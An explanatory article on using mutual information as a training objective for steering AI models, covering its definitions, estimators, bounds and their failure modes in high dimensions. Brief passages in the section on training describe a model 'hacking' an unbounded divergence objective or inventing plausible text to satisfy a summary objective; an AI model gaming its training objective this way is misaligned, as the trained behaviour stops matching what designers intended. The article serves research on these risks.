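# How reliable mutual information objectives are for steering AI models

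## What mutual information is and how it becomes a training objective

Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is the average amount by which knowing one variable, X, reduces uncertainty about another, Y. It is zero only when the two are independent. Some machine learning researchers raise it during training to make a model's answers depend on a document, an image or a set of written principles, while others lower it to stop a model from relying on a feature such as an applicant's gender. Nobody can compute mutual information exactly for long texts and images, so researchers train models on a substitute. The method's reliability depends on how closely that substitute tracks mutual information, and on whether mutual information is a good description of the wanted behavior.

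Mutual information goes back to Claude Shannon's 1948 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, which examined how much information gets through a noisy line. Suppose a line carries 1,000 binary digits a second, zeros and ones equally often, and noise flips one in a hundred. Shannon subtracted the receiver's remaining uncertainty about the message from the 1,000 bits sent each second, which gives 919 bits a second. Subtracting only the errors would give 990, but the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. That method would also credit a line of pure noise with 500 bits a second, because half the digits would be right by chance, as they would if the receiver tossed a coin. Shannon's method gives zero for that line. Robert Fano later gave the quantity its present name.

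### The basic quantities

Entropy is the average uncertainty of a variable:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats; one bit is about 0.69 nats. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin with heads on both sides has none. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once X is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two, and it comes out the same whichever variable one starts from:

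I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

It follows that two discrete variables can never share more information than the smaller of their entropies.

Suppose a fact is equally likely to be yes or no, and a reporter gets it right 90% of the time in either case. Before the report, the listener's uncertainty is one bit. Afterward, the two answers have probabilities of 90% and 10%, so the remaining uncertainty is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits. The mutual information between the fact and the report is the difference, about 0.53 bits, which is just over half of the original uncertainty.

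A second route to the same number runs through the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. It changes if P and Q swap places, and it has no upper limit, because it grows without end as Q gives less and less probability to something that P makes likely. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the true joint distribution of X and Y and the distribution they would have if they were independent, which is the definition that Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, start from:

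I(X;Y) = D( p(x,y) ‖ p(x)p(y) )

The term inside the average, log [p(x,y) / p(x)p(y)], is the pointwise mutual information of a single pair. In the example, the pair "the fact is yes and the reporter says yes" has probability 0.45. It would have probability 0.25 if the report were unrelated to the fact, so it scores log₂ 1.8, or +0.85 bits. Each pair with a mistaken report has probability 0.05 instead of 0.25 and scores −2.32 bits. Reports are correct with probability 0.9 and mistaken with probability 0.1, so the average score is again 0.53 bits. A single pair can score below zero although the average cannot, which matters because training usually rewards one answer at a time.

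Most steering objectives also have to hold some variable fixed. The conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z) measures how much information X and Y share once Z is known. If a listener has already seen the outcome, the reporter's statement adds nothing, so the conditional mutual information is zero. Conditioning can also increase mutual information. Two independent coin tosses share no information, but someone who knows whether they matched can work out either toss from the other.

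A robotics example shows why conditioning matters. In *ReSteer*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) study robots that ignore a new instruction in the middle of a task. They approximate steerability by I(A;L|S), the information that the instruction L gives about the action A once the robot's state S is known. Researchers usually record demonstrations one task at a time, so the arm's position reveals the task for most of each recording, and a robot trained on such data can learn to rely on that position alone. In those recordings, the unconditional mutual information between instruction and action could be high even though the conditional version would be close to zero.

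### Two properties

The data processing inequality is the theorem that processing a variable cannot increase its mutual information with another: I(X;g(Y)) ≤ I(X;Y) for any function g, with or without added noise. If a friend relays the reporter's statement, also with 90% accuracy, the retold version is correct 82% of the time and carries about 0.32 bits.

This theorem is the main reason to use mutual information for removing a feature. If a representation (the list of numbers by which a model encodes an input) holds zero information about gender, then no classifier can recover gender from it, however powerful the classifier is. Weaker criteria do not give this protection. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) points out that methods which remove only what a linear classifier can find leave traces that a nonlinear one can easily detect. The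 guarantee assumes that the later classifier has no other source of information about the feature, such as an applicant's first name in a separate field.

Mutual information also stays the same under any reversible relabelling. A reporter who is wrong 90% of the time conveys 0.53 bits, the same as one who is right 90% of the time, because a listener who knows this can swap yes and no. A reporter who always lies conveys a full bit, as much as one who always tells the truth.

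This indifference is useful for storage and transmission, where the code used for a message should not matter. Shannon deliberately set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem. Simai and colleagues also consider the invariance an advantage when the goal is to preserve content, because a rival measure of dependence can favor representations that suit its own geometry. In steering, however, meaning usually matters. Someone who asks a model for an honest report does not want a perfectly consistent lie, even though the lie can carry the same information.

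### Three uses in steering

To make a model's output depend on something, designers train the model to increase the mutual information between the two. Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024) do this with a response and the written principles in the prompt in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information Learning to Follow Principles without Preference Labels*. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that models often reasoned well about a picture they had misread, so in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* they aim to make the output depend on the image. In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) train a model to keep a running summary of a long conversation or document, and aim to keep that summary tied to what the model has read.

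Removing a feature requires reducing mutual information. Strictly, the representation Z should be independent of the feature, but this is hard to impose directly, so *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018) relaxes the requirement to a penalty on the mutual information between them. The penalty is not enough by itself, because a representation made of random numbers would satisfy it perfectly and be useless. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) therefore states the task as maximizing I(Z;X), where X is the original representation, while keeping I(Z;A) for the unwanted feature A at or near zero. When A is fully erased, I(Z;X) cannot exceed H(X|A), the uncertainty in X that remains once A is known.

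The information bottleneck turns the tension between keeping and discarding into a single formula. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, look for a compressed version T of an input X that still predicts a target Y, by minimizing

I(T;X) − β I(T;Y)

The number β sets the exchange rate. At zero, the cheapest solution maps every input to the same point; as β grows, T keeps ever finer detail. Everything then depends on the choice of Y. If X is a recording of speech, a code built around the transcript can discard the sound of the voice, while one built around the speaker's identity has to keep it. Tishby and colleagues offer this as an answer to the question of relevance that Shannon had left out, although the formula only passes the question on to whoever picks Y. (A later claim, that deep networks carry out this trade by themselves as they learn, became a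 dispute of its own.)

### From a wanted behavior to a trained model

Each of these projects follows the same steps. The designer starts with a behavior, chooses variables to represent it, and takes the mutual information between them as the goal. The designer then replaces the mutual information with an estimator or a bound, replaces the bound with a surrogate objective that a computer can optimize, and trains the model on the surrogate.

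The work of Fränken and colleagues shows each step from a desired behavior to a training loss, and each step can fail in its own way. The behavior is following a constitution, a short list of written principles. The variables are the user's query X, the constitution C and the response Y, and the goal is to maximize I(Y;C|X). Because that quantity is intractable, they use InfoNCE, a lower bound based on how well a scoring function, or critic, picks out an item's true partner among K candidates. The bound can never exceed log K, whatever the true value. Here the critic is the language model's own probabilities, and the candidates are different constitutions for one response and different responses to one constitution. The surrogate is an ordinary cross-entropy loss, which trains the model to give each response a higher probability under its own constitution than under the others.

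The chosen variables may not capture all of the behavior. Jeong and colleagues first consider rewarding a summary for how well it predicts what will matter later, such as the answers to questions about a paper. They argue that a model could meet this goal by inventing plausible text that happens to correlate with the answers, because the objective doesn't require the summary to be based on what the model read. They therefore add a term for the mutual information between the summary and its immediate sources. The range of values each variable takes also matters. If training used a single constitution, C would have no entropy and I(Y;C|X) would be zero however well the model obeyed it. Fränken and colleagues have a language model write each principle along with its opposite, so the objective measures whether one can tell from a response which of these alternatives the model was given.

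Even when the variables are well chosen, mutual information can reward the wrong relation between them. A model that broke each principle in its own recognizable way would score as high as one that obeyed, just as the constant liar conveys a full bit. A better estimator would not fix this. To avoid the problem, Fränken and colleagues rely on the assumption that a pretrained model already weakly links principles to the behavior that fulfils them, so that training strengthens a connection that points the right way. Chen and colleagues guard against the problem more directly. They use I(A;L|S) to find the states in which a robot ignores its instructions, but they judge steerability by switching the instruction, running the robot and counting completed tasks.

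Estimation brings errors of size and errors of direction. A common lower bound, the one Jeong and colleagues adopt, replaces the true probability of Y given X by a critic's guess q:

I(X;Y) ≥ H(Y) + average of log q(y|x)

The shortfall is the average KL divergence between the true distribution and the guessed one. A listener who wrongly believes that the 90% reporter is right 98% of the time would calculate about 0.41 bits by this formula, though the report carries 0.53. An underestimate is tolerable when the goal is to raise the information, since the true value is at least as high as the bound. Removing a feature requires an upper bound, because a lower bound can fall to zero while the information stays unchanged. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* raises this objection to the popular method of training an encoder to fool a classifier, since fooling one classifier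 does not limit what a stronger one could find. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* avoids the problem by deriving erasure functions from theoretical bounds, because mutual information is hard to estimate from finite samples.

A surrogate may also drop the feature that made the original formula measure information. Mutual information compares the distribution of Y for a given X with the true average of Y over all X. Tishby and colleagues cite a lemma that replacing this average with any other distribution gives a larger number. If someone assumed that the 90% reporter says yes nine times in ten, when the true share is half, the calculation would give 1.27 bits about a fact that contains only one. Wang and colleagues maximize the KL divergence between a model's output distributions with the full image and with a large part of it masked. This would be a conditional mutual information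 if the masked output were the true average over all images that agree with the visible patches. But the masked output is just what the model produces from the masked image, and training can increase the divergence by making that output worse.

Some substitutions are partly justified. Simai and colleagues prove that once Z is independent of the unwanted concept C, maximizing I(X;Z) is equivalent to minimizing H(X|Z,C), which justifies training a decoder to reconstruct X from Z and C. However, they use squared error as the loss, and they acknowledge that a small squared error does not by itself show that the content worth keeping has been preserved.

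The last step is training, which can go too far or fall short of its goal. In over-optimization, the surrogate keeps improving while the behavior stalls or gets worse. Fränken and colleagues warn that pushing their objective too far can produce gibberish, and they limit the number of training steps in the early rounds to keep the model near its starting point. Wang and colleagues warn that a model may "hack" their divergence, which has no upper limit, and they add a penalty on the entropy of its outputs. The risk is greater here than in ordinary uses of the same bounds because the model writes the responses it is scored on, so each update changes the data as well as the score. Training can also fall short. The guarantees of Simai and colleagues apply to a representation with perfect independence and perfect reconstruction, and they do not ensure that any actual training run will reach it.

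## How mutual information is estimated from samples

The formulas for mutual information require probabilities, but researchers usually have only a list of observed pairs. An estimator approximates mutual information from that list, with two kinds of error. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging the estimates from many fresh samples of the same size. Variance is how widely those estimates scatter. Values below are in nats unless marked as bits.

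The simplest estimator divides the range of each variable into intervals, counts the sample pairs in each cell, and puts the observed frequencies into the definition of mutual information. Wide intervals hide some of the dependence between the variables, and narrow ones leave most cells empty. With ten intervals per coordinate, two five-dimensional variables need ten billion cells.

### Counting neighbors

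Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, replaced the fixed cells with neighborhoods that adapt to the data. Their method goes by the initials KSG. For each of the N observed pairs, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest neighbor, where the distance between two pairs is the larger of their distance in X and their distance in Y. If X and Y are single numbers, this draws a square around the point that just reaches its k-th neighbor. The method then counts the points n_x whose X value lies closer than that distance, whatever their Y value, and the points n_y whose Y value does. The estimate is

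I(X;Y) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)]

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm except for small numbers.

The formula compares the number of neighbors found with the number expected if X and Y were independent. For example, with 1,000 points and k = 10, suppose about 100 points have an X value close to that of a given point, and about 100 have a close Y value. Under independence, the square should hold about 100 × 100 / 1,000 = 10 points. It does hold 10, so the point contributes roughly zero. If only 50 points are close in X and 50 in Y, the expected number is 2.5. The square still holds 10, four times as many, so the point contributes about log 4, or 1.4 nats (1.3 with the digamma function).

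KSG builds on an older way of estimating entropy from the average distance between each point and a neighbor, since tightly packed points mean low entropy. Such an estimate assumes that the density is constant within the neighborhood, and the resulting error depends on the neighborhood's size. KSG therefore uses the same distance for H(X), H(Y) and H(X,Y) instead of estimating each separately, so much of the error cancels when they are combined. For independent variables, Kraskov and colleagues found no bias in any distribution they tried, but they had no proof that this always holds.

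KSG's remaining bias comes from densities that vary within a neighborhood. The bias grows with the number of dimensions, because even the nearest neighbor is far away in high dimensions. KSG takes little compute and needs no training, but its neighbor counts change in jumps, so it provides no gradient for training a model.

### Lower bounds from a critic

A neural network can estimate mutual information without learning any density, by learning to distinguish true pairs from shuffled ones. Shuffling joins each X to the Y of some other pair. It destroys the dependence but leaves each variable's own distribution intact, so shuffled pairs are samples from p(x)p(y). The critic gives every pair a score f(x,y). Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, built their estimator MINE on a formula due to Donsker and Varadhan:

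I(X;Y) ≥ (average of f over true pairs) − log (average of e^f over shuffled pairs)

The inequality holds for any critic f and becomes an equality when f is the pointwise mutual information plus any constant. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) derives it from the bound that replaces a true conditional probability with a guess q. The derivation uses q(x|y) = p(x) e^f(x,y) / Z(y), where Z(y) makes the probabilities sum to one. The unknown p(x) then cancels, so the bound doesn't require the entropy of X.

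The reporter who is right 90% of the time illustrates the formula. The ideal critic gives log 1.8 = 0.59 to a correct report and log 0.2 = −1.61 to a mistaken one, which averages 0.37 nats over true pairs. Shuffled reports are right half the time, so the average of e^f is 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1, and its logarithm is zero. The bound is therefore 0.37 nats, which equals the 0.53 bits calculated earlier. An overconfident critic that doubles both scores lowers the bound to 0.74 − log 1.64 = 0.24 nats.

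The NWJ bound, named for Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, avoids the logarithm:

I(X;Y) ≥ (average of f over true pairs) − (average of e^(f−1) over shuffled pairs)

The best critic for the NWJ bound is 1 plus the pointwise mutual information, with no free additive constant, so the critic's scale must also be correct. For any given critic, the NWJ bound is no higher than the Donsker-Varadhan bound. When 1 is added to the overconfident critic's scores, the NWJ formula gives 0.10, while the Donsker-Varadhan formula still gives 0.24.

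NWJ has an advantage in training, where the averages come from small batches. A batch average is unbiased, and so is the NWJ estimate built from it. The logarithm of a batch average tends to be too low, and Donsker and Varadhan's formula subtracts that logarithm, so its estimates tend to be too high for a given critic. Poole and colleagues conclude that MINE's estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Belghazi and colleagues reduce the corresponding bias in the gradients with a moving average across batches, and Poole and colleagues show that the corrected gradients are those of a different, valid bound.

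Both formulas average an exponential, which causes high variance. Suppose Y is an exact copy of X, and X takes one of a million equally likely values. The mutual information is log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. The ideal NWJ critic f is 14.8 for a matching pair, so e^(f−1) is a million, and e^(f−1) is zero for any other pair. On average, one shuffled pair in a million matches, so the true average of e^(f−1) is 1 and the bound is 14.8 − 1 = 13.8. But a batch of 1,000 shuffled pairs has a 99.9% chance of containing no match, and then the estimate is 14.8. About one batch in a thousand contains a match, which raises the batch average to 1,000 and lowers the estimate to −985. The mean estimate over many batches is 13.8, although no single batch gives that value.

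If none of the shuffled pairs in a batch is a match, Donsker and Varadhan's formula with an ideal critic takes the logarithm of zero and gives an infinite estimate. Real critics produce finite scores, but a critic that is never given a match among the shuffled pairs can keep raising its score for matches without penalty. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) explains that events too rare to appear in the sample can dominate an average of exponentials. A better critic does not solve this problem, since even with the ideal critic the variance of NWJ grows exponentially with the true mutual information, according to *Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* (2021).

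### InfoNCE and its ceiling

InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced, turns the comparison into a multiple-choice question with K candidates for each item y, all but the true partner drawn at random from the data. The bound is

I(X;Y) ≥ average of log [ e^f(x,y) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ e^f(xⱼ,y) ) ]

where x is the true partner and the sum runs over all K candidates, including x.

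The ceiling follows in one step. Dividing e^f(x,y) by the plain sum gives the probability P that the critic assigns to the true partner. The factor 1/K in the denominator adds log K, so the whole expression equals

log K + average of log P

A probability cannot exceed 1, so log P is never positive and the estimate cannot exceed log K. The estimate is therefore at most 0.69 nats with two candidates and 6.93 nats with 1,024, whatever the true mutual information is. For the copied variable with 13.8 nats, even a perfect critic choosing among 1,024 candidates would give an estimate of about half the true value. Raising this limit by one nat takes 2.7 times as many candidates.

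The ceiling also keeps the variance low. The exponential for the true pair appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so a rare, very high score cannot distort the average as it does in NWJ. When the mutual information is large, InfoNCE therefore has high bias and low variance, while NWJ with a good critic has low bias and high variance. Poole and colleagues mix the two with a weight α between 0 and 1, which raises the ceiling to log(K/α) but increases the variance somewhat. In their tests, no setting gave both low bias and low variance when the information was large and the batch small.

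InfoNCE falls short even when log K is high enough. Let Y be a copy of X, with four equally likely values, so that the two share 2 bits. With four candidates the ceiling is also 2 bits. But a random candidate sometimes has the same value as the true partner, and the critic can then only guess between them. Averaging over all the cases gives 1.32 bits, and 64 candidates give about 1.97. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, point out that the gap never closes completely for any finite K. (They also state a formula for the highest possible score, which gives 1.19 bits for variables that share 2 bits when there are four candidates. The example reaches 1.32, so the formula cannot be right in general.)

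An InfoNCE critic also learns less than the critics in competing estimators, because it learns the ratio p(x,y) / p(x)p(y) only up to a factor that can differ for each y. Multiplying e^f by the same factor for every candidate leaves the choice unchanged. The critic's scores are therefore not pointwise mutual information, and averaging them does not estimate mutual information. Ryu and colleagues fix the scale by adding examples in which every candidate is random and the right answer is "none of these". The critic's log ratios can then be averaged over true pairs, which removes much of the bias, but the result is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

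### Subtracting two entropies

Another family of estimators uses the identity I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X). McAllester and Stratos fit one model to Y alone and another to Y given X, then subtract the second model's loss from the first's. The loss is the cross-entropy, the average of −log q(y), where q is the model. It equals the true entropy plus the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model. The average contains no exponentials, so its variance stays moderate even when the entropies are large.

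An estimate that subtracts one upper bound on entropy from another can be too high or too low, so it is not a bound on mutual information. A poor model of Y alone raises the estimate, and a poor model of Y given X lowers it. For example, suppose a reporter is right about a yes-or-no fact 90% of the time and says yes half the time, but a listener believes the reporter is right 98% of the time and says yes 90% of the time. The listener's cross-entropy is 1.74 bits without the fact and 0.59 bits with it. The difference is 1.15 bits, although a yes-or-no fact can carry at most 1 bit.

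Foresti and colleagues trace much of the bias in this family to inconsistent models, where averaging the joint model over X does not reproduce the separate model of Y. Training a single network for both reduces the problem but may not remove it. Another remedy is to use normalizing flows, neural networks that compute reversible transformations. Transforming X and Y separately in this way leaves their mutual information unchanged, so one flow can reshape X and another can reshape Y until each follows a bell curve. If the pair is then jointly Gaussian with correlation r, the mutual information is −½ log(1 − r²), which is 0.83 nats for r = 0.9. The bias now comes from assuming that the reshaped pair is jointly Gaussian.

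*FMMI* (2025) learns a velocity field, which gives the speed and direction each point should move to turn one distribution gradually into another. Entropy rises where the field spreads points apart and falls where it squeezes them together, so the total change in entropy equals the field's average divergence along the way. A flow from true pairs to shuffled ones changes the entropy by H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), which is the mutual information, so the method doesn't need to learn these entropies separately and subtract them.

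### Comparing denoisers

Diffusion models, best known as image generators, learn to remove noise from data. Franzese, Bounoua and Michiardi (2023), in *MINDE*, use them to measure information. One version of their method adds increasing amounts of noise to X and trains a network to undo it, sometimes with Y as an extra input and sometimes with a blank in its place. From this the network learns the score s, the direction in which the density of the noisy data rises fastest. If Y carries information about X, the scores with and without Y differ, and the mutual information is

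I(X;Y) ≈ average of ∫ (g(t)²/2) ‖s(xₜ|y) − s(xₜ)‖² dt

where xₜ is the noisy version of X at time t and g(t) sets how fast the noise grows.

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *MMG*, work directly with the denoising error. Let γ be the ratio of signal to noise. The mutual information is half the area between two curves, the smallest possible squared error without Y and the smallest possible squared error with it:

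I(X;Y) = ½ ∫ [error(γ) − error(γ | Y)] dγ

For two Gaussian variables with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the error without Y is 1/(1 + γ). Knowing Y leaves X with a variance of 0.19, so the error with Y is 0.19/(1 + 0.19γ). Half the area between the curves is ½ log(1/0.19), or 0.83 nats, which matches the exact formula.

The bias in these methods comes from imperfect networks and, in MINDE, also from stopping the noise at a finite level. Errors shared by both scores cancel in the subtraction, but the remaining error can raise or lower the estimate, so neither method gives an upper or a lower bound. Yu and colleagues find that MINDE underestimates mutual information when it is high, because the true scores then change too sharply for a network to approximate accurately. For independent variables, the estimate is too high, because the formula squares any difference between the learned scores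 and adds it to the total.

MINE, FMMI and the diffusion methods all require new training for each dataset. *ALICE* (Franzese, Rossi and Michiardi, 2026) instead trains a single network on a wide range of synthetic distributions, then gives it samples from a new distribution as context. For each test pair, the network predicts a velocity field once with noise on both variables, once with noise on X alone and once with noise on Y alone. A fixed formula turns the differences between these predictions into an estimate. The bias of the estimate depends on the number of context samples, and its variance on the number of test pairs.

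### Upper bounds from a reference distribution

When the model under training produces Y itself, it often supplies the exact probability p(y|x). The missing piece is p(y), the average of p(y|x) over all inputs. A simple substitute is some other distribution r(y) that does not depend on x. Multiplying and dividing by p(y) inside the logarithm shows what this does:

average of KL( p(y|x) ‖ r(y) )
= average of log [p(y|x) / r(y)]
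= average of log [p(y|x) / p(y)] + average of log [p(y) / r(y)]
= I(X;Y) + KL( p(y) ‖ r(y) )

The last term is never negative, so the divergence from any fixed reference is an upper bound on mutual information, and equals it only when r matches the true average. In the earlier example, assuming that the 90% reporter says yes nine times in ten gave 1.27 bits, of which 0.53 are mutual information and 0.74 come from the wrong reference. The excess can also be the whole result, as when a reporter who always says yes conveys no information but diverges by one bit from a fifty-fifty reference.

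The same steps work for conditional mutual information. If the reference r(y|z) may depend on a third variable Z but not on X, the average divergence equals I(X;Y|Z) plus the average KL divergence from p(y|z) to r(y|z).

A known p(y|x) also removes the need to train a critic, because, as Poole and colleagues note, log p(y|x) is an ideal critic for InfoNCE. The lower bound then compares the probability of y under its own input with its average probability under all K inputs in the batch. Averaging over only the other K − 1 inputs gives an upper bound instead. The true mutual information lies between the two bounds, but in small batches the upper one has large bias and variance. In the example of the copied variable, the other inputs usually give y a probability of zero, which makes the upper bound infinite.

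### Which bounds are safe to optimize

It is safe to maximize a lower bound on mutual information or to minimize an upper bound. If training raises a lower bound to 3 nats, the true value is at least 3 nats, and if training reduces an upper bound to 0.1 nats, the true value is at most 0.1 nats.

Minimizing a lower bound on mutual information, or maximizing an upper bound, does not guarantee that the information itself changes in the same direction. Minimizing a lower bound trains the model to lower it while the critic is trained to raise it. This is the weakness already noted in training an encoder to fool a classifier, and it doesn't arise in maximization, where both are trained to raise the bound. An upper bound can rise without any gain in information if the output only moves away from the reference, as with the reporter who always says yes.

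When an objective has several mutual information terms, the choice between an upper and a lower bound must be made separately for each. The information bottleneck calls for an upper bound on I(T;X) and a lower bound on I(T;Y). Poole and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reduce the dependence among the parts of a representation, where earlier methods had minimized lower bounds. They write the dependence as the sum of the information that each part carries about the input, minus the information that all the parts carry together. An upper bound on each term of the sum and a lower bound on the subtracted term give an upper bound on the dependence.

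The guarantee applies to exact averages, so an estimate from a batch can fall on the wrong side of the true value. Differences of entropies and diffusion estimates have no such guarantee and can err in either direction. The guarantee also applies only to the level of mutual information, not to changes in it. A lower bound can rise from 1 nat to 2 because the critic has improved, while the true value stays at 3 or even falls from 5 to 3.

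## Why estimates fail in high dimensions

Mutual information is hard to estimate in high dimensions because samples cover the space too thinly to reveal the shape of the distribution, and because the variables can share more information than any sample of practical size could confirm.

The number of cells that samples must cover grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Dividing each of ten coordinates into ten intervals gives ten billion cells, and a small color photograph has 3,072 coordinates. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) reports that methods based on counting cells or neighbors often break down beyond about ten dimensions.

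This count does not apply directly to critics, because they don't have to estimate the density. They have a different limit, which depends on how much information the variables share.

### How much a sample can certify

The lower bounds described so far hold for exact averages. Someone with only N sampled pairs needs a number, computed from those pairs, that stays below the true mutual information 99% of the time whatever distribution the data came from. McAllester and Stratos proved that such a number is always small. With 50 or more samples, at least 96% of the time it is no higher than

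2 ln N + 5 nats

With a million samples, an estimator can therefore certify at most about 33 nats, and certifying 100 nats would take at least 4 × 10²⁰ samples. A better estimator would not raise this limit, because the theorem covers every procedure that computes a number from samples.

The number of dimensions matters, though it does not appear in the formula, because more coordinates can carry more information. Two Gaussian variables with correlation 0.9 share 0.83 nats, so 128 independent pairs share 106 nats in total.

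The argument relies on a rare component that a sample can miss. Suppose a procedure is given P exactly and N samples from Q, and must return a lower bound on the KL divergence D(P‖Q) that is correct with at least 99% probability, whatever Q is. Let Q′ be a distribution that draws from Q with probability 1 − 1/N and from P with probability 1/N. Q′ gives every outcome at least 1/N of the probability that P gives it, so D(P‖Q′) cannot exceed ln N. But there is at least a one-in-four chance that N samples from Q′ all come from Q, and then the procedure cannot distinguish Q′ from Q. If it returned more than ln N over 4% of the time for Q, it would therefore return a false bound over 1% of the time for Q′. To keep its guarantee, it must return at most ln N at least 96% of the time for Q.

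Mutual information is a KL divergence, but applying the argument to it requires assuming that we know the joint distribution and can only sample from the marginals, which McAllester and Stratos call awkward. They instead derive the limit of 2 ln N + 5 from the fact that a lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on entropy.

Suppose X takes one of a billion equally likely values and Y is a copy of X, so that the two share 20.7 nats of mutual information. A sample of 1,000 pairs will almost certainly contain no repeated values. If X had only ten million equally likely values, the true mutual information would be 16.1 nats, but 95% of samples would still contain no repeats. A procedure that returned more than 16.1 nats for every sample without repeats would therefore overestimate the mutual information 95% of the time in the smaller case. Knowing exactly how Y depends on X does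 not prevent this error, since the example takes the copying rule as given.

This result contradicted Belghazi and colleagues' published theorem that the number of samples MINE needs grows only polynomially. McAllester and Stratos traced the error to how the proof used Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can differ from the true average, given the range of the quantity being averaged. The proof used the range of the critic's score f, but MINE averages e^f. If f can reach M, then e^f can reach e^M, so the required number of samples grows exponentially with M.

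### Variance and self-consistency

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, put a number on the noise in these estimators. Even with an ideal critic, the variance of NWJ with n shuffled pairs is at least

(e^I − 1) / n

where I is the true mutual information in nats. The same expression applies to MINE when n is large. With 10 nats and 128 shuffled pairs, the standard deviation of NWJ is at least 13 nats, more than the quantity itself. To bring it down to 1 nat takes about 22,000 shuffled pairs at 10 nats and 485 million at 20.

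Song and Ermon's estimator, SMILE, reduces the variance by clipping the exponentials at a fixed maximum before averaging them. Clipping can shrink the term that the formula subtracts, so the estimate can exceed the true value. When Abdelaleem and colleagues tried SMILE on data with 8 bits of mutual information, its estimates rose far above that value as the sample grew.

For training, the exact value may not matter. An estimator that always returned half of the true mutual information would still rank two models correctly. Song and Ermon therefore proposed three tests of self-consistency, none of which requires knowing the right answer:

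- Independent variables should give an estimate of zero.
- Processing X or Y should never raise the estimate, and attaching a function of X to X itself should leave it roughly unchanged.
- Two independent copies of the same pair of variables should together give twice the estimate for one copy.

None of the estimators tested on images passed all three tests. Estimators that fit generative models to the data failed the independence and data-processing tests, where the true mutual information is low, while critic-based estimators failed the additivity test, where it is high. Failing additivity matters for steering because, if the estimate levels off as the true information grows, a model gets less reward for using a second, independent fact than for using the first.

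### A benchmark with known answers

In July 2026, Foresti and colleagues compared seven estimators on data with known mutual information. For the synthetic tests, they drew pairs from distributions whose mutual information has an exact formula, and sometimes passed each variable through a reversible neural network, which changes the shape of the data but not the mutual information. For the image tests, they paired pictures with the same label. If the label is all the two pictures share, and each picture reveals its label, the mutual information equals the entropy of the label, which is 2.3 nats for ten equally common classes. They also paired handwritten digits with related levels of brightness, which allowed values up to 5 nats.

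Two of the estimators count neighbors (KSG and a weighted alternative, WKL), and three use critics (MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE). The other two are versions of the diffusion estimator MINDE. MINDE-C is the version described earlier, and MINDE-J learns to denoise both variables together.

No method was best in every setting. In one to three dimensions, the neighbor-counting estimators were more accurate than the critic-based ones, especially at high mutual information, and needed far less computing. The critic-based estimators were accurate with as few as 500 samples when mutual information was low, but became inaccurate when it was high. MINDE best handled increases in dimensions and mutual information, but it needed the most samples and tended to overestimate when it had few.

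The image results depended heavily on how Foresti and colleagues prepared the pictures. The table gives the error in nats for same-label pairs, whose true mutual information is 2.3 nats. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small color photographs in ten classes. An embedding is a short list of numbers that an image network computes from each photograph.

| Estimator | MNIST, raw pixels | CIFAR-10, 16-number embeddings | CIFAR-10, 512-number embeddings |
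|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | too slow | 0.00 | too slow |
| WKL | too slow | 2.30 | too slow |
| MINE | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| NWJ | 1.36 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| InfoNCE | too slow | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| MINDE-C | 0.51 | 0.12 | unstable |
| MINDE-J | unstable | 6.50 | unstable |

The critic-based estimators failed completely on the raw CIFAR-10 photographs but were almost exact on the embeddings. On the photographs, the critics had trouble finding the one shared feature, the class, among thousands of pixel values. The sampling theorem can't explain this failure, because the mutual information, 2.3 nats, is far below what can be certified with tens of thousands of pairs. MINDE has a different weakness on the embeddings, since it must learn all the variation in them, including what the two pictures don't share.

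Another test used 100,000 samples of variables with 64 coordinates each, sharing 128 nats. MINDE-C estimated about 100 nats when the data were Gaussian, 82 and 72 for two other distributions, and only 50 when the data were "correlated uniform". The uniform data are the Gaussian data with each coordinate mapped onto the interval from 0 to 1. This mapping is reversible, so the mutual information is identical. But the uniform density drops abruptly to zero at its edges, and a network has difficulty learning the sharp change in the score there. This is worrying for training, which constantly reshapes a model's representations, because such a change could halve the estimate while the information stayed the same.

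The 100 nats are also far above the 28 that 100,000 samples can certify under the theorem. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because MINDE doesn't guarantee that its estimate is below the true value. Foresti and colleagues show that the number of samples MINDE-C needs grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, as long as the scores stay smooth. That condition is easier to meet when the information is spread out, as it is here at 2 nats per pair of coordinates.

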